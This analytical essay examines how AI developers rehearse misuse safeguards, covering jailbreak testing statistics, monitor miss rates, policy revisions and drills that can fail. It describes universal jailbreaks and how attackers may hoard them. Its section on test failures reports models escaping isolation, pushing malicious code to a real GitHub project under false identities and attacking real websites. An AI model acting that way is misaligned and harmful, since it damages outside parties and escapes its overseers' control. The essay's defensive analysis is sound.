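| What to block in biology | Anthropic went from a few weapons topics to almost the whole subject | Expired at launch |
| What to block in cybersecurity | Anthropic widened the margin in June and redrew the line in September | Expired within months |
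| Known attacks | Still useful for testing, but they do not cover newly guarded tasks | Unclear |

Anthropic's boundary between low-risk and high-risk cyber requests is bound to go out of date, because it depends partly on what other models can do. Anthropic regards searching for a flaw as low-risk if other models can find the flaw too. Suppose public models can find flaws up to difficulty 5 on some scale, and a new model can find them up to 8. Searching for a flaw of difficulty 6 would then count as high-risk. Once a public model can find that flaw, blocking the search protects nobody, and the boundary should move. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so a boundary that was right at launch could be out of date within half a year.

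In biology, the line between allowed and blocked topics moved for a different reason. Anthropic had changed its mind about which users were dangerous. That could happen again with the next model, so developers should record the reason for each rule with the rule. For example, if they have recorded that the classifier allows a topic because a novice could not use the answer, they will know immediately to reconsider that topic when the concern shifts to experts.

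The most explicit link between a failure in live use and a later decision concerns how jailbreaks are scored. Anthropic wrote that the events of June showed the industry needed a consistent way to assess jailbreaks, and it drafted its severity criteria in response. But this lesson came from the more capable model that Anthropic had been rehearsing for. If Anthropic had agreed on such criteria with officials while practising on Opus 4.7, it could have used them in the argument over the Amazon report.

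There is less evidence than there should be on whether attack data carried over to more capable models. Anthropic's 2025 retraining test showed that data from old attacks can help defend against new ones, but only within a single biology exercise. Its posts on the launch and return of Fable 5 give no comparable result for attacks it collected on Opus 4.7.

The company could measure this without affecting any customers. It would train a second copy of the Fable 5 cyber classifier without the data it had collected from Opus 4.7, and set the cut-offs so that both versions block the same share of harmless requests. It would then test both on attacks that testers and real users made after 9 June. If the version with the Opus 4.7 data stopped clearly more of them, the difference would show how much the data from those 54 days helped.

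## Whether practice creates false confidence

A developer that has run its safeguards for a year without a known disaster may conclude that they work. It could be mistaken because too few people tried to defeat them, because someone defeated them without being noticed, or because a more dangerous model will attract more determined attackers. Its staff may also have grown used to problems that should worry them.

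### How little a clean record rules out

Suppose five capable attackers try to get past a safeguard and all fail. If each has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)^5. The highest p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

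The true success rate could therefore be as high as 45 percent. It may well be much lower, but five attempts can't show that.

| Attackers who tried, all without success | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For large numbers, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Applied to the hours that paid testers spent on Claude Fable 5, the same rule gives a limit of one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. If attackers around the world spend 10,000 hours on such a model in a year, they would find about 30 universal jailbreaks at a rate just below that limit. To bring the expected number below one, the developer would need 30,000 hours of testing without finding one, or about 17 people working full time for a year.

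These limits also apply only to attackers who resemble the testers. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Some safeguards had become much harder to beat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, with the time rising from minutes to several hours. That is real progress, but several hours is not long for someone prepared to spend weeks on a weapon. AISI adds that safeguards vary hugely between developers and types of request. It does not name the two models, so outsiders cannot tell whether practice on the first strengthened the second.

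In cybersecurity, AISI's results from 2026 show no such improvement. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. By then, OpenAI had developed and adjusted its cyber safeguards over three earlier models. On the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

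AISI had advantages that a criminal lacks. It knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and saw each classifier decision as it happened. An outsider would probably need longer, though nobody has published how much longer.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 with automated attackers, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best universal jailbreak they found succeeded 10 percent of the time against the full safeguards on a set of hacking tasks. After repairs, the success rate of that one jailbreak was zero. Four private firms spent more than a month looking for others, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before the launch. But OpenAI also reports that AISI expects further testing to turn up jailbreaks similar to those AISI had already found, so the work was probably not finished.

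The same caution applies to improvements from one model to the next. In its account of the launch, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks on the new model to check that they still fail. This protects against accidental regressions, but a model can pass every time and still be vulnerable to a method that nobody has tried on it.

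### Successes that nobody counts

A record of live use contains only the misuse that somebody noticed. If monitoring detects a share d of all successful misuse and has detected none so far, the actual number of successes could still be as high as about 3/d, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is just under four if monitoring catches 80 percent of successful misuse, and 30 if it catches 10 percent.

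OpenAI has published detection rates that give an idea of d. For GPT-5.6, it assembled difficult examples from real traffic, its investigators' cases and synthetic conversations, and measured how many of the high-risk ones its monitoring system flagged.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged from the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Flagged from the answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Flagged overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
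| Missed overall | 5.2% | 19.4% |

The system missed about one in five high-risk cyber examples. It probably does better on plain requests, because OpenAI chose hard cases, but it could do much worse on a new kind of attack, because somebody had already found or thought of every example in the set.

The figures also show that counting layers can be misleading. The two cyber checks missed 25.1 and 20.2 percent of cases, so if their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 5 percent. Assuming "overall" means that at least one check flagged the example, the actual figure is nearly four times as high. Checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point, so the two checks mostly fail on the same examples.

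Some serious misuse, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, does obvious damage. But a spy who copies files wants the victim never to find out, and someone who gets help with a biological weapon may need months or years of laboratory work before there is anything to see. A first year with no visible incidents is therefore very weak evidence that the safeguards held against those threats.

### Attackers with more to gain

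A less dangerous model attracts less determined attackers, and persistence matters a great deal in finding jailbreaks. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who answered all eight questions each spent at least 33 hours. Suppose 1,000 curious people spend two hours each on a weak model and then lose interest, while a later model attracts ten criminal groups that spend 200 hours each. Both models face 2,000 hours of attacks, but if a universal jailbreak takes 50 hours of continuous work, only the criminal groups spend long enough to find one.

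The groups that worry developers most may find a jailbreak on a weak model and keep it secret so they can use it on a stronger one. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks, for example, includes mid-tier nation states, terrorist groups and organised criminals. Waiting is risky for such a group because the developer may retrain its classifiers in the meantime and close the gap by accident, so frequent classifier changes make hoarding less attractive. Still, having no reported jailbreaks in the early period could mean that nobody succeeded or that the people who did had a reason to wait.

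Running safeguards early gives attackers practice too. OpenAI says its hired testers do not start from scratch with each new model, because many build up knowledge and techniques over several launches. Hostile users can do the same, though with less information. The operator of the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case learned within weeks to send blocked requests to other companies' models.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from this practice. AISI's fortyfold increase suggests that defenders got ahead in biology between 2024 and 2025. Its two cyber tests of 2026 suggest no clear gain for either side, although AISI's access may have differed between them. A developer should therefore give little weight to a weaker model's record when judging whether a stronger model's safeguards will hold. It needs well-paid, patient people to test the stronger model itself, and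 both Anthropic and OpenAI have used such testers. The weaker model's record is better evidence about things that do not depend on the attacker, such as computing costs and how quickly staff can retrain a classifier.

### Getting used to warnings

Even sound test results don't help if the people who read them have stopped taking them seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and one of those joints failed on the cold morning of the launch. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but engineers had found such damage after a flight in 1981. They investigated, decided that the seals had enough margin, and flew again. Each time damage recurred and the shuttle came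 home safely, their decision looked more justified, and they came to accept worse damage.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody needed to hide anything or break a rule, because reviewers discussed the problem and accepted it in the formal reviews before each flight. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which, by the calculation above, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12 percent per flight.

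A safeguards team could drift in the same way. If a jailbreak stays open for a month and no harm follows, the team may begin to see a month as a normal repair time. It can notice this drift by comparing the delay with a target written down earlier. Anthropic did something like this, rather than treating the delay as normal, when it reported that its repairs had taken longer than it hoped.

Lee Clarke, another sociologist, studied plans for disasters that the planners had never experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called some of them fantasy documents, because they mainly served to persuade people that an organisation had the danger under control. One example is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, equipment arrived late and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

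Rehearsal should fix a fantasy document by replacing its guesses with experience. But if staff rehearse only the easy parts, it can also make the plan more convincing than it should be. A developer can practise retraining a classifier every month, but it is much harder to practise for a state-backed group that has a working universal jailbreak and keeps it secret.

Evidence from other fields suggests that drills can improve performance when the emergency is specific and fairly common. *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott et al., 2008) studied births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. After a hospital began training its maternity staff for this, the share of affected babies injured at birth fell from 9.3 to 2.3 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, but the hospital could check the training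 against hundreds of real cases.

The evidence is much weaker for rare disasters. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on these exercises and found more evidence about participants' knowledge and confidence than about their performance in later emergencies. Confidence is a particularly poor measure of preparedness because it would also rise if the exercise had misled participants.

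An exercise can also reveal a failure that nobody then repairs. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government had still not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations, and it had planned mainly for influenza. Anthropic's year of practice with narrow biology classifiers was similarly limited because the company came to worry about a different group of users. Severe jailbreaks are more like pandemics than difficult births, so developers should not assume that drills will help as much as they did in the maternity ward.

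### The pause pledge and the safeguards

In February 2026, nine months after it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Under the previous version of its policy, the company had undertaken not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) limits the promise to delay to two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up research in a field such as AI itself:

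- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument for theirs. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

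If one competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Only some of the revisions to the policy gave Anthropic more freedom, though someone looking for normalisation of deviance could find a pattern in the policy's history.

| Date | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
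| October 2024 | Anthropic replaced prespecified tests for its thresholds with a case it argues afresh each time, and allowed six months between some assessments instead of three | Fewer fixed requirements |
| May 2025 | It excluded sophisticated insiders from those its ASL-3 security must stop, eight days before launching Opus 4 | Narrower protection |
| February 2026 | It limited the pause pledge, but added regular risk reports and some external review | Mixed |
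| April 2026 | It stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations as well | Slightly stricter, but not binding |
| May 2026 | It redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| July 2026 | It required fully unredacted risk reports to reach at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Fewer internal readers |

The May 2026 change, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5, shows how hard it can be to identify drift. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team. It must now be able to replace a scarce specialist, which sounds harder to reach. But Anthropic's current wording includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old wording concerned damage far beyond it.

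Anthropic publishes these changes with its reasons, but this only weakly separates them from the Challenger case, because NASA's engineers also recorded and justified what they accepted. The content of the reasons matters more. The engineers Vaughan studied relied on the seals having survived earlier flights. Anthropic said it limited the pledge because of competition from less careful developers, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It does not argue in the policy that its safeguards had worked so well that a pause had become unnecessary.

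Anthropic's handling of its safeguards also fits the parallel badly. The ASL-3 protections stayed binding. Four months after the rewrite, the company gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model, and it made the classifier even stricter after the Amazon report. A team made complacent by a quiet year would hardly have chosen to block so many harmless requests. Some of the tightening came under government pressure, but Anthropic chose the wide margin before the export order.

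So the policy rewrite is poor evidence that rehearsal made Anthropic overconfident, but it does raise a different problem. If a rehearsal showed that the safeguards were too weak for the next model, the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait. Under the new one, the company can in most situations weigh that result against what competitors are doing. A developer that has not bound itself to act on such results may discover a weakness in time and still not change its plans.

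### Failures where the safeguards were off

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred in test environments, where the safeguards that developers had practised with did not apply. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes a July cybersecurity evaluation in which testers asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also created false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the attack failed.

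Anthropic later restarted the test many times from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of these runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The testers had run Mythos 5 without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour.

There were similar cases at other companies:

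- OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests, and reached data and credentials at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
- A testing contractor's error gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and the model broke into a real website and altered its database.
- OpenAI's models also reached the public internet during evaluations by outside organisations. OpenAI notes that the testers were using reduced safeguards that did not reflect ordinary deployment.

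AISI, which tests other organisations' safeguards, also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

No customer was trying to cause harm in these cases, so they were not misuse in the usual sense, but they show a limit of rehearsal. A developer can spend a year learning how its classifiers behave on customer traffic and learn nothing about a test laboratory that runs the same model without those classifiers. A clean record with customers may even draw attention and staff away from the laboratory, although nothing published shows that this happened.

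Developers cannot leave on classifiers that block attacks during such tests, because testers need to measure how well the model can attack. They could run the classifiers in shadow mode, alerting a person instead of blocking, but in a hacking test the classifiers would fire constantly. A better alarm would respond to something that should never happen in the test, such as traffic to an address outside the simulated network.

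Technical isolation is a more reliable protection, because it leaves the model with no route to the internet and no working passwords for real services. Meta now promises to have an independent party confirm the isolation before each evaluation and to keep real company names out of its scenarios. Developers can also rehearse detecting a breach by placing a harmless fake target just outside the test network and checking whether anyone notices when a model contacts it.

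### A rehearsal that can fail

A rehearsal gives false confidence when no result could count as a failure. Four features make failure easier to see, and developers already have parts of each.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test requests | Planned in 2025 to run its monitors on attacks by paid testers | Tests its monitors for misbehaving AI agents on recorded and simulated incidents |
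| Outside testers | Government institutes and public reward programmes | Government institutes and private firms |
| Pass marks fixed beforehand | For biology, classifiers at least as robust as the first version; none for cybersecurity in its scaling policy | A general standard, applied by an internal safety group |
| Published misses | A detection rate for one monitoring system, but none for the biology updates | Detection rates for biology and cybersecurity |

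The most direct way to address undetected successes is to plant harmful requests, because the developer knows how many it sent. If it sends 300 realistic ones through ordinary-looking accounts and its system catches them all, the miss rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1 percent. The reviewers must not know which accounts are fake, or they will look more carefully than usual. Neither company appears to have published a blind test of this kind on live traffic. Business Standard describes an OpenAI test on simulated incidents, but it concerns agents that evade supervision, not people who misuse a model.

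The planted material should include whole conversations. In a November 2026 research paper, covered in the same article, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss a user who changes the context step by step. It recommended having another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and recording a failure if the tested model answers inappropriately at any point.

Outside testers have found most of the weaknesses that developers have published about their own safeguards. In 2025, AISI's biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to build universal jailbreaks. For this testing, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, and the option to switch off individual safeguards and test the rest. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a new reward programme for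 cyber jailbreaks on that model.

Outside testing still depends on the developer's cooperation. AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's final fixes to GPT-5.5 worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model. A developer could avoid this by giving testers the exact version it is about to release and enough time to repeat the test if something goes wrong.

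With two independent groups of testers, a developer can also estimate how many jailbreaks neither has found. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose an internal team finds 20 jailbreaks, outsiders find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The outsiders rediscovered a quarter of the internal team's finds (5 of 20), so their 10 are perhaps a quarter of all there are:

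20 × 10 / 5 = 40

The two groups together found 25, which leaves about 15 unfound. The true number left is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy ones. Anthropic aims to find more through internal testing than through its reward programmes, but that goal compares only the lengths of the two lists. The overlap between them would be more informative.

Without a pass mark set in advance, a developer can explain away any result. Suppose OpenAI had announced that it would release GPT-5.6 only if AISI, with all its special access, needed at least 40 hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak. The model would have failed, and OpenAI would have had to delay it or explain in public why it was lowering the mark. Instead, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported, and it released the model widely, knowing that AISI expected to find more.

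That decision may have been right. OpenAI also relies on closing the accounts of users who repeatedly attempt misuse, and it argues that broad access to cyber abilities currently helps defenders more than attackers. But because OpenAI did not publicly set a threshold, outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

When Anthropic abandoned its fixed tests in 2024, it argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires, and that the most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. This is a good argument against fixing the questions on a test of dangerous abilities. It is less persuasive for tests of safeguards, because the standard for passing can be an outcome, such as the hours a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak, and the testers can choose new methods each time.

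The last feature, publishing misses next to false positives, shows whether a developer gave up some safety for convenience. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives both rates for the model's own refusals in biology, before any classifier intervenes. The strongest version wrongly refused 1.1 percent of harmless requests in a test set, compared with 8.3 percent for GPT-5.5. On the most dangerous requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.2 to 5.7 percent, which OpenAI calls a slight safety regression. Readers can judge whether this tradeoff was worth it, which they cannot do for Anthropic's August update to its biology classifiers.
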